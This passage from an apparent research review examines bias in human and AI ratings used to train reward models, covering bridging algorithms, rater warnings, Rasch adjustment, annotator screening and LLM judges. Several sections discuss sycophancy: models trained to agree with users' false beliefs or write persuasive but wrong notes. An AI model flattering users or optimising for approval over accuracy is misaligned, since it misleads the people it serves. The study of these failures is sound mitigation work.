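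Two difficulties remain with either version. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each group before comparing scores across groups. The least satisfied group also isn't always the one with the best claim. If a small group strongly dislikes Scots and everyone else is happy either way, this rule effectively gives the small group a veto.

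### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), uses a rule that gives no single group a veto and doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note appeared under the post if a large enough share of its raters found it helpful. But volunteers tended to approve of notes from their own political side, and on 28 February 2022 the platform switched to what it calls a bridging algorithm.

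Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the central formula, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's own leniency. The product $f_u f_n$ is the effect of viewpoint, and it is positive when the user and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, $i_n$, is used as the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm infers the camps from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

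Suppose 90 raters from one camp all rate a note 1, and 10 raters from the other camp give it an average of 0.2. A second note averages 0.8 in both camps. Plain averaging ranks the first note higher, at 0.92. Leaving aside $\mu$ and leniency, the formula splits the first note's ratings into a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint effect of plus or minus 0.4. The second note therefore ranks higher, at 0.8, and the first camp's nine-to-one majority does not affect the result.

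*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared matched samples of notes and contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. Those estimates come from the algorithm's own model, but a separate analysis of who rated whom also found that contributors sorted less cleanly into two opposing groups. The share of negative interactions, however, rose from 32% to 39%.

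It is less clear that the notes got better. The researchers had ten people judge 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). Fewer notes also received a verdict under the new rule. The switch happened only once, for everybody, so other changes on the platform may explain some of what followed.

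Li and colleagues propose using the same idea to train AI. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, calculate the note's $i_n$ from those predictions, and use that as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback.

X has since taken a step in this direction with its AI note writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system includes a version of the Grok model with extra training on what Community Notes raters found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display. These figures don't show how much the extra training contributed, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model, several filters that reject weak drafts, and another model that deletes notes after poor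 early ratings.

AI may be able to win approval from raters with different politics without such training. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that raters on the left, on the right and in between all rated AI-written notes more favourably than human-written ones.

Approval from both sides doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained for it might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle into a bland style that offends nobody. The formula removes only what divides the camps, so it leaves shared biases in place. Anything that pleases all the camps, including a confident tone or standard English, counts towards $i_n$ as if it were quality. Bridging would help with a prejudice against Scots if one camp held it, the other didn't, and the algorithm had picked up that division. On X the main division appears to be political, so a prejudice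 common to both political camps would still affect the scores.

### Ratings from people like you

All these rules produce a single score that every customer sees. A platform can instead show customers how people like them rated something. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested this in an online market with 2,279 participants, all either under 30 or over 50. Each participant could pay to take one of two pop-culture quizzes and earn money for correct answers, or earn a fixed sum by doing a dull counting task. People who took a quiz could then rate it from one to five stars.

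In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone. Participants entered one at a time and saw the average rating so far. The last 15 of the 30 people in each market, who had the most ratings to go by, earned 14% more than without ratings.

In other markets, one quiz suited younger people and the other suited older people. In a pretest, older people earned £4.00 on their own quiz and £2.38 on the other, while younger people earned £3.89 and £2.46. Pooled ratings didn't raise average earnings in these markets, but they did affect who earned what. When the quiz for the young was rated one star higher than the other, young participants earned £0.77 more. Older ones seemed to lose about £0.19, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Early ratings influenced later choices, so a participant's earnings depended partly on who had happened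 to arrive first.

Showing the ratings separately for each age group solved most of the problem. The last 15 participants in those markets earned 13% more than the last 15 in markets with pooled ratings. Withholding a quiz's ratings until it had five made no difference to average earnings. So the problem came from averaging the ratings of two kinds of customer together, not from a few unlucky early reviews.

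The experiment is well designed, with 14 separate markets for each type of rating, but it was an easy case for filtering. The researchers had built the quizzes around age, and about nine in ten pretest participants did at least as well on the quiz for their own age group. Participants also had no reason to be prejudiced against a quiz. The result shows that filtering helps when tastes really differ and the platform knows which characteristic divides them.

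### Would personalised reward models do the same?

The counterpart in AI training is a reward model that scores a reply for a particular user or group instead of for everyone. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish this approach from their own, which looks for one policy that is fair to all groups. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from only women or only conservatives, which is a crude version of group-specific scoring. Nobody asked those groups whether they liked the resulting models better, so the gain that Bohren and colleagues found for quizzes remains untested for these models.

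Personalising the reward would make a prejudice stronger in replies to users who share it, but keep it out of replies to everyone else. Suppose 30% of users pick standard English over Scots 80% of the time when the replies are equally good, and the rest have no preference. Together, they pick standard English 59% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 5 and a base model that uses each half the time, everyone would get standard English in 86% of replies. With a separate reward for each group, the first group would get it almost always, and the others half the time.

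Fitting a reward model to each user seems a clear improvement for choosing the dialect of a reply that only the user will read, whether the preference is prejudice or taste. That distinction becomes important when the reply affects someone else. A manager who thinks less of applicants with Scottish names may give a thumbs up to summaries that play down their experience, and a reward model fitted to that manager will learn to score such summaries highly. Pooling would at least dilute the manager's prejudice with other people's judgements. The filtered star ratings have the same flaw when customers are rating a person. If prejudiced customers see only each other's ratings of an electrician, the ratings predict their satisfaction quite well, but the electrician still loses work because of their prejudice.

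Flattery is a similar case, except that the user is the one harmed. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat, and rewards replies that agree, would get a model trained on those ratings, with no other raters to counter the error.

Personalising by demographic group adds another risk, because the group may be a poor guide to the individual. Age predicted the better quiz for about nine participants in ten, but people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics agreed only modestly about which replies were toxic. Similarly, not all speakers of African American Language want replies in it.

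Developers could limit these harms by personalising length, tone and dialect while rewarding accuracy and how a reply treats other people in the same way for every user. They would need separate ratings for each of these qualities, because they can't tell from a single thumbs up for the manager's summary whether the manager liked its brevity or what it left out.

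## Can bias be corrected by guiding raters or adjusting their scores?

Some kinds of guidance make reviews fairer, but warnings about prejudice have had mixed results and sometimes made the problem worse. Statistical adjustment can remove differences between harsh and lenient raters, but removing a bias that all raters share also requires a measure of how good some of the work was that doesn't come from those raters.

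### Writing comments before giving stars

Most feedback forms ask for stars first and comments second. Cho and Kaaua (2026), in *A Moment for Reflection*, tested asking for comments first. Participants received service that was equally good overall, but the order of the good and bad moments varied, as did the servers' demographic characteristics. The order of the moments biased the star ratings. Participants who wrote comments first showed less of this bias, apparently because writing made them think back over the whole experience.

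The experiment found no demographic bias, so it can't show whether reflection reduces it. Cho and Kaaua suggest the same change for collecting AI training data. It seems most useful for long conversations, where a user may otherwise judge the chatbot by its last reply. A developer that already collects written justifications could easily ask raters to write them before choosing.

A platform can also check what customers write. *Reputation Agent* (Toxtli and Richmond-Fuller, 2020) describes a tool that looks for complaints about things a worker couldn't control. If it finds one, it shows a polite message beside the text box that explains why the review may be unfair and suggests rewriting it.

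In a test of the tool, 480 people imagined a bad experience that wasn't the worker's fault. In one scenario, an Uber driver followed the recommended route, but heavy traffic made the passenger miss a meeting and lose a contract. Only 10% of participants wrote a review that was fair to the driver when using an ordinary text box, compared with up to 70% when using the tool. Across Uber, a food delivery service and a freelance marketplace, participants corrected about two thirds of the reviews that started out unfair.

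Some of those who refused had reasonable objections. About a quarter of them thought the worker should have done more, for instance because a good driver knows the city without GPS. Another fifth felt that changing an honest review would be lying. These people disagreed with the tool's use of the platform's policies as the standard of fairness.

The tool can catch a complaint about traffic because the customer writes it down, but it can't detect racial bias when a passenger gives a Black driver four stars and writes "nice ride". Checking annotators' justifications would have the same weakness. It could catch an annotator who cites a reason the instructions rule out, but not one who rejects a reply for its dialect and writes that it "didn't flow well".

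### Warning raters about their own prejudice

Universities have tried a more direct approach with student evaluations of teaching. In *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019), Peterson, Biederman and colleagues added a statement to the evaluation forms of randomly chosen students in four large courses at Iowa State University. They told these students that women and instructors of colour receive lower ratings for the same teaching, and asked them to resist stereotypes and focus on the course.

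Students who saw the statement rated female instructors 0.30 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale, depending on the question. Ratings of male instructors barely changed. The effect is large, about the size of the bias found in earlier experiments, but it comes from 159 evaluations of just two women.

Later trials mostly failed to repeat the effect. Mitchem, Rupnow and Jaeger (2025), in *Replication of an Intervention to Mitigate Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, tried the statement across a biology department for three semesters. It sometimes raised women's scores but often had no effect. Genetin and co-authors found that a warning about bias had no significant effect at two colleges of Ohio State University, but that a reminder of how much the evaluations matter to instructors raised the scores of women from ethnic minorities.

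In *Reducing discrimination in the field*, a study in France, Boring and Philippe (2021) found that simply asking students not to discriminate had no significant effect. Telling them about past discrimination at their own university reduced the bias, mainly by changing how male students rated female teachers.

A similar message backfired in Spain. Ayllón and Zamora (2025), in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, randomly divided all 14,164 students due to evaluate courses at the University of Girona into three groups. One group received a link to a video about unconscious bias in general. A second group's video said that women get lower scores for equally good teaching, and that this bias often comes from male students. The third group got no video. Compared with that group, scores on a five-point scale changed as follows:

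| Video and students | Scores of male lecturers | Scores of female lecturers |
|---|---|---|
| General bias, all students | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Gender bias, male students | −0.020 | −0.128 |
| Gender bias, female students | −0.020 | +0.011 |

Only −0.069 and −0.128 were statistically significant. The general video therefore narrowed the gap by lowering men's scores instead of raising women's. The explicit video led male students to give women even lower scores, mostly in education, psychology and nursing, where male students are a small minority. Ayllón and Zamora think these students may have felt accused.

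These results are uncertain. The relevant measure for bias is the change in the rating gap between male and female lecturers, which is 0.042 points for the general video. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that change is about 0.03, so it could easily be due to chance. For male students and the explicit video, the same calculation gives a change of 0.108 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is also inconclusive. However, the videos had only 1,238 views from 9,433 invited students, so the effect on students who watched may have been larger.

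The effect of a warning about bias may depend on whether raters recognise that bias in themselves. *Bias intervention messaging in student evaluations of teaching* (Kim, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian trial with 185 students that tested a warning about bias against women and against instructors from non-English-speaking backgrounds. After the warning, male students raised their scores for everyone except men from English-speaking backgrounds. Female students lowered their scores for those men and left the rest unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest that students may not recognise a bias in favour of instructors who resemble them.

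Raters may also overcorrect. Washington State University's *Fear of appearing prejudiced can inhibit accurate performance feedback to women* (2024) describes research by Sheppard and colleagues on three years of album reviews in *Rolling Stone*. Among albums with the same star rating, reviewers devoted more words to praise when the artist was a woman. If fear of seeming prejudiced already inflates some feedback, warning raters about bias could inflate it more.

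Raters who are warned about bias still don't know how much to adjust their scores. Suppose half the annotators mark Scots down by 0.5 and the rest don't, so that the average penalty is 0.25. If a warning leads everyone to add 0.25 to replies in Scots, the average comes out right, but every rating is still off by 0.25. If only a tenth of the annotators were prejudiced, the average penalty would be 0.05, and the same adjustment would make Scots replies score 0.2 too high on average. The instruction from the home-repair platform research, to judge only whether work is good or bad, avoids this problem because raters don't have to estimate their own prejudice.

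### What do annotators' instructions achieve?

Paid annotators get far more guidance than passengers or students. For an early RLHF project on summarisation, OpenAI had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria, and gave them written descriptions of what some of the scores meant. A summary could score at most 5 for accuracy if it contained anything, however small, that wasn't in the article.

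Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, measured how well the raters agreed when two or more had scored the same summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the results were:

| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 |
| Coverage of important points | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.31 |

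These figures are low partly because most raters gave a lot of sevens, which makes agreement by chance more likely. On accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

Raters agreed almost as much on coverage, which had no concrete rule, as on accuracy, which had one, so the rule may not explain why accuracy came first. More importantly, every rater had the instructions, so the figures measure how much people agreed while using them, not the effect of the instructions. To measure that effect, a developer would have to randomly assign raters different instructions.

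Better agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings were fairer either. OpenAI's instructions for coherence asked for summaries that were "free of English errors", though they put understandability first. A rater who mistakes the grammar of Scots or African American Language for errors could mark it down while following the instructions exactly. Stating which dialects count as correct English would rule out that reading of the instructions, but someone would still have to check whether raters' scores changed.

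### Removing a rater's severity

If guidance doesn't make raters equally strict, a developer can adjust their scores afterwards. Exam boards have long done this with the many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to OpenAI's data. It describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \rho_j - \delta_i - \tau_{jk}$$

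Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of response $n$, $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$. For example, it may be harder to score well on coverage than on coherence. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ is how hard it is to move from score $k-1$ to score $k$ with rater $j$. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, so a response must be unusually good to get the top mark.

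Suppose a severe group of raters scores reply A, a lenient group scores reply B, and both groups score reply C. Every score is either a 3 or a 4, and $\delta$ and $\tau$ are zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Severe group giving a 4 | Lenient group giving a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 40% | not scored |
| Reply B | not scored | 77% |
| Reply C | 27% | 73% |

B has a higher raw average than A, 3.77 to 3.40. But the groups also rate C differently, even though its quality is the same for both. In log-odds, 27% is −1 and 73% is +1, so the groups' severities differ by two points. If their average is set to zero, the severe group has a severity of +1 and the lenient group −1.

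Reply A's log-odds are −0.4, and adding back the severity of 1 gives a quality of 0.6. Reply B's log-odds are 1.2, and subtracting the leniency of 1 gives a quality of 0.2. So A is better, and raters of average severity would give it a 4 about 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for B.

The adjustment depends entirely on C, the only reply that both groups scored. In real datasets, shared replies must link all the raters, directly or through other raters, but no single reply needs a score from everyone. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five ratings per response as an example and warn that even this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same response.

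When one rater compares two replies, the rater's severity cancels out, as the earlier subtraction showed. The Rasch model is therefore most useful for scores like star ratings, including those that developers use to decide which version of an AI model is best.

### Did the best summariser change?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model for that decision. Their data contained 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers, AI models, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. Two models trained to imitate example summaries had the highest raw average ratings among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback outranked them and the human-written summaries. One of these two apparently had unusually severe raters, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale.

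It isn't clear how much of this change is a real correction. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would lower all 19 scores by about the same amount, and the raw averages should already be nearly fair. The different thresholds could explain some of the change, but their effect would have to be large.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately to each source of summaries, because they couldn't estimate a single model that included the source. Each rater therefore gets a separate severity estimate for each source. If a rater is harsher on one AI model's summaries, those summaries may be worse, and adjusting for severity could remove a real difference in quality. Ranking scores from separate fits also requires a common zero point. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, which seems right.

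Such statistical models may be unreliable with small samples. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested related models in 18,000 simulations based on six AI benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. The simulations concerned test questions instead of human raters, but the small-sample problem may also apply with only 19 sources of summaries.

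The severity estimates may be more useful for finding raters who need help. A developer could, for example, ask the most extreme 5% of raters about their scores. An unusual rater may have misunderstood the instructions or noticed something the others missed.

### Correcting ratings towards the consensus

Platforms can try something similar without a full statistical model. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating the effect of rating bias on reputation systems*, proposed a method for sites where people rate films:

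1. Start with each film's average rating.
2. Work out how far each user's ratings typically are from those averages.
3. Move each of the user's ratings by that distance towards the film's current score.
4. Average the moved ratings and repeat the last two steps until the scores settle.

The distance in the second step is

$$d_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } (Q_\alpha - r_{i\alpha})^2}$$

where $r_{i\alpha}$ is user $i$'s rating of film $\alpha$ and $Q_\alpha$ is the film's current score. A user who always rates one star too high has a distance of 1, so the method takes a star off each of their ratings.

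Wu and colleagues tested the method on ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. It ranked films more consistently across two overlapping MovieLens samples than plain averages did. Results were mixed on whether it finds good films. In the largest MovieLens dataset, it was the best at picking films nominated for Academy Awards, but another method did better for the Golden Globes. The method they tested also found less popular nominees that other methods missed.

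They also report that users with a good reputation under their method make small errors, but this is nearly circular, since the method calculates reputation from those errors.

The method starts from the average rating, which is a serious weakness when most users share a prejudice. Suppose every user thinks a Scots toast deserves 3.5 but gives it 3.0. Nobody differs from the average, so the method changes nothing. If one user in five gives the fair 3.5, and the same gap appears in everything they all rate, the average is 3.1. The method then lowers the fair user's rating by 0.4 and raises the others by 0.1, so the average stays at 3.1.

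### Why a shared bias survives

The Rasch model has the same weakness, because a severity term applies equally to everything a rater scores. A penalty for Scots applies only to some replies, so it needs a term of its own. Leaving out criteria and thresholds, the model becomes

$$\text{log-odds} = \theta_n - \rho_j - \gamma_j g_n$$

where $g_n$ is 1 if the reply is in Scots and 0 if it isn't, and $\gamma_j$ is rater $j$'s penalty for Scots. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect depends on both the rater and the reply.

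Adding the term isn't enough. The toast in Scots has a quality of 3.5 and every rater marks it down by 0.5, so it gets the same ratings as a toast with a quality of 3.0 and no penalty. In general, lowering the quality of all Scots replies and every rater's penalty by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from any number of ratings which version is true.

The ratings can still show how raters differ. If one person's penalty is 0.7 and another's is 0.3, the model can estimate the gap of 0.4, provided both have scored replies in Scots and in standard English, including some that other raters also scored. If one of them has seen only Scots, the model can't separate that person's penalty from ordinary severity. Even if every rater scored every reply, the model couldn't determine that the average penalty is 0.5.

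To find the average, the developer needs some replies whose relative quality is known without asking the raters. One option is to have a Scots speaker write the same toast in both varieties, since the two versions should be equally good. If raters score the Scots version 0.5 lower, the developer can add 0.5 to the other Scots toasts' scores, which restores the better toast's lead of 0.3.

Only part of the data needs matching. If raters choose between the two versions directly, about 400 independent choices would be enough to estimate a penalty of 0.5 to within roughly 0.2 in either direction. (They might guess the purpose, so comparing each version with the same third reply would be safer, though it would take more ratings.)

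The correction is only as accurate as the match in quality between the two versions. If the Scots version is clumsy and deserves to score 0.2 lower, the developer will overcorrect by 0.2. The translation program that Mire and colleagues used shows how easily that could happen. A single correction may also be wrong for some uses, since raters might dislike Scots in a contract but not in a toast.

Developers can also check ratings against objective outcomes. They can test whether code runs or a sum is right, then see whether raters still score one group of correct answers lower. In the restaurant study that Brookings summarises, servers' speed and sales served as similar checks. Sales are an imperfect check, though, because a diner who dislikes a server may also order less.

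Sometimes an organiser knows what is causing the bias. In *Debiasing Evaluations That Are Biased by Evaluations*, Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues study ratings that depend on how the raters themselves were evaluated. Students often give a course a higher rating if it gave them a high grade, and authors rate peer reviews higher if the conference accepted their paper. The university knows the grades and the conference knows its decisions, which the ratings alone don't contain. A developer could similarly record whether a chatbot's reply agreed with the user who rated it.

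A toast has no correct answer and no sales figure, so matched texts are probably the best option. They measure how much raters prefer standard English, but the developer still has to decide that this preference shouldn't count.

### Whom does screening remove?

Developers can also drop unreliable annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, a greeting and a friendly answer, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, one gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

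These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

Inconsistent annotators were also more permissive. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed annotators with high inconsistency, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. In the results, 13 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6.)

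Screening could therefore change how cautious a model becomes. But it isn't clear that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and as strict as possible. If most of the prompts were fairly harmful, strict annotators would have less room to contradict themselves, which could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some close votes.

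Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening out inconsistent raters in this dataset probably wouldn't remove mainly women or mainly conservatives, for example. That is reassuring compared with screening out raters who disagree with the majority, which can remove careful people with unusual views. But screening for inconsistency would still remove the more permissive raters, whatever group they belong to.

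Screening annotators for consistency doesn't protect against prejudice. An annotator who always marks Scots down by 0.5 passes every consistency check, and so does one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. If the fairer annotators are less consistent, removing them would make the remaining group more prejudiced.

It may be better to remove some questions from the data than to remove raters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no real preference, often because the exchange was something like a greeting. Dropping such exchanges would remove noise without removing anyone's views on harder questions. Clearer instructions might help more on topics about which people have mixed feelings. Nobody knows yet whether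 either change would produce a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues say this is also unknown for their own filters.

### Penalising agreement in the reward

A developer who can't fix the labels can still correct the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

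$A$ is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections. These are the weights that training gives to the two kinds of reply, so the penalty makes them equal. If every agreeing reply scores 0.2 above every correction, the penalty is simply 0.2.

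When scores vary, the penalty depends on the strength of the training, $\beta$. In the earlier example, agreeing replies scored 1, most corrections scored 0, and one correction in twenty scored 3. The penalty is 0.33 when $\beta$ is 1. It is zero when $\beta$ is 2, because the corrections that scored 3 already make agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected policy stays closer to what ordinary training would produce than any other policy that doesn't agree with false beliefs more than the base model does. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply to a prompt, so training still prefers the clearer and better written ones. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the base model agrees with a false belief half the time, the corrected model may too.

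Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It stops agreement from rising on average but allows it to rise on some prompts. They didn't test either version by training a model. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a developer picked the highest-scoring of several replies.

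Everything depends on detecting agreement reliably, and on knowing that the user is wrong. A model can endorse a belief without saying so, for instance by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing reply in five. With a gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 10, a base model that agrees half the time would change like this:

| Type of reply | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
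|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| Agreement the detector catches | 40% | 70% | 24% |
| Agreement the detector misses | 10% | 18% | 45% |

The penalty helps, since total agreement rises to 69% instead of 88%. But the detector misses most of the agreement that remains. A developer who checked the result with the same detector would see agreement fall from 40% to 24% and might conclude that the problem was solved. A reliable check would require human raters or a different detector.

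The same penalty could in principle correct a preference for standard English, with $A$ marking the dialect instead of agreement. Detecting a dialect is probably easier than detecting a subtle endorsement, and matched texts could show how large the penalty should be. The developer would still have to choose how often the model should use each dialect, because the base model's habits aren't a neutral starting point. Shapira and colleagues mention that another language model could be used to detect agreement, but any bias in that model's judgements would then affect the penalty.

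## Do AI judges avoid the biases of human raters?

AI judges don't feel the guilt and fear that inflate customer ratings, and in two large audits they were mostly stricter than people. But their strictness varies widely between models and can jump when a company updates one. They also treat some groups differently than human raters do, and different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### How an AI judge's score enters training

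In the simplest arrangement, an AI judge compares pairs of answers in place of slower and costlier human raters, and the developer trains on its choices as if people had made them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the known faults of such judges include favouring longer answers, answers they see first, and answers from models like themselves.

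The judge can also score replies directly during training, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. In experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, the policy wrote eight replies to each medical or scientific question. A judge read each reply alongside the rubric and gave it a single score. The training algorithm converted the scores into

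$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average of the eight scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the eight scores}}$$

and made replies with a positive advantage more likely.

A judge's general harshness cancels out here, as it does in a pairwise comparison. If a judge takes two points off each of the eight replies, the average also falls by two, so each reply stays the same distance from the average. Leniency does harm only if the judge gives so many top marks that good and excellent replies tie.

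Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good retirement toasts, four of them in Scots, and the judge scores the Scots ones 0.1 lower. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the Scots toasts get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. A penalty of two points would give the same advantages. When replies differ little in quality, this formula can give a small bias as much influence on training as a large one, though Liu and colleagues didn't test for that.

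An AI judge that gives whole-number scores would often miss a difference of 0.1. But developers can average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found this average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. Finer scores separate close replies better, but they also allow smaller biases to affect the result.

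### Does leniency disappear?

When marking essays, AI judges mostly haven't picked up people's generosity. They could have done so without having the feelings behind it, because they learned from human writing and often from human ratings.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, and 11 of them mark 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human markers. The other 11 models averaged below the human markers, by up to 189 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

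The human scores for the Brazilian essays come from essay-correction websites, and the data don't show who gave them, so they are a weak standard. The English essays are a better check because two trained people marked each one. All 11 AI judges gave lower average scores than those markers in all four sets of essays. Severity also varied 8 to 15 times as much from one AI judge to another as it did among the trained markers.

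A developer could easily miss these differences, because the usual check is how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. All 12 judges, whether generous or very harsh, had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Brazilian essays.

Harshness matters most when a score has to reach a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with one severe judge. After Sunkavalli adjusted the judge's scores using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Asking the same judge several times made its scores steadier but hardly more accurate.

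### What happens when the judge changes?

Sunkavalli also compared successive versions of the same judges on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Two changes made the judge more generous and three made it harsher, so its scores show no sign of steady inflation. But sudden shifts in scoring can do similar damage. If a developer scored old replies with Sonnet 4.5 and new ones with Sonnet 4.6, the new replies could score much lower even if they were no worse. A reward model trained on comparisons built from those scores would learn false differences in quality, just as it would if human annotators' standards had shifted.

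Regular checks can catch most such jumps. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. But a developer can't always go back to the old judge. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

### Does one good trait lift all the scores?

A rubric should help a judge consider each quality separately. Human markers often fail to do this, and they may give an essay extra credit for its argument because its sentences are elegant. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

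Sunkavalli measured the halo effect by checking whether a judge's scores for different criteria rose and fell together more than the essay's overall quality would explain, with 0 meaning no halo. In the planned comparison, AI judges appeared to have slightly more halo than people, but the two groups scored different essays on different criteria. In a later check on the same English essays, the typical AI judge showed less halo than either of the two human markers: 0.19 compared with 0.36 and 0.47 on one set, and 0.37 compared with 0.53 and 0.59 on the other.

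Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second check wasn't in the original plan. Asking about each criterion in a separate request is an easy precaution, and it roughly halved the halo among six inexpensive judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Do AI judges treat groups differently?

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine AI models the same ten questions that people had answered about social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They used a Rasch model to separate how hateful each comment was from how readily each rater judged comments to be hateful.

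All nine models were more likely than the median human rater to rate a comment as hateful, but their strictness varied by question. They were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but less likely than their general strictness would predict to rate it as dehumanising someone or calling for violence. Question order also affected the ratings, though the effect was clear only in the four least capable models. Putting the genocide question first cut one model's odds of choosing a more hateful answer by 46%.

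The models' strictness also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 126 combinations of model and group, and 82 showed a significant shift, far more than chance would produce. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall strictness would predict, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people.

These shifts show that the models and human raters disagree about particular groups, but not which side is biased, because Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings as the standard. If people were too tolerant of insults to Muslims, a fair judge would look oversensitive. Matched texts like those in the dialect study avoid this problem, provided the two versions are equally good.

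The judgements of the four small models that Lai and colleagues tested were least similar to those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The gap was modest. About 22% of these men and 29% of these women were among the quarter of annotators closest to a model, compared with the roughly 25% expected if similarity had nothing to do with demographics.

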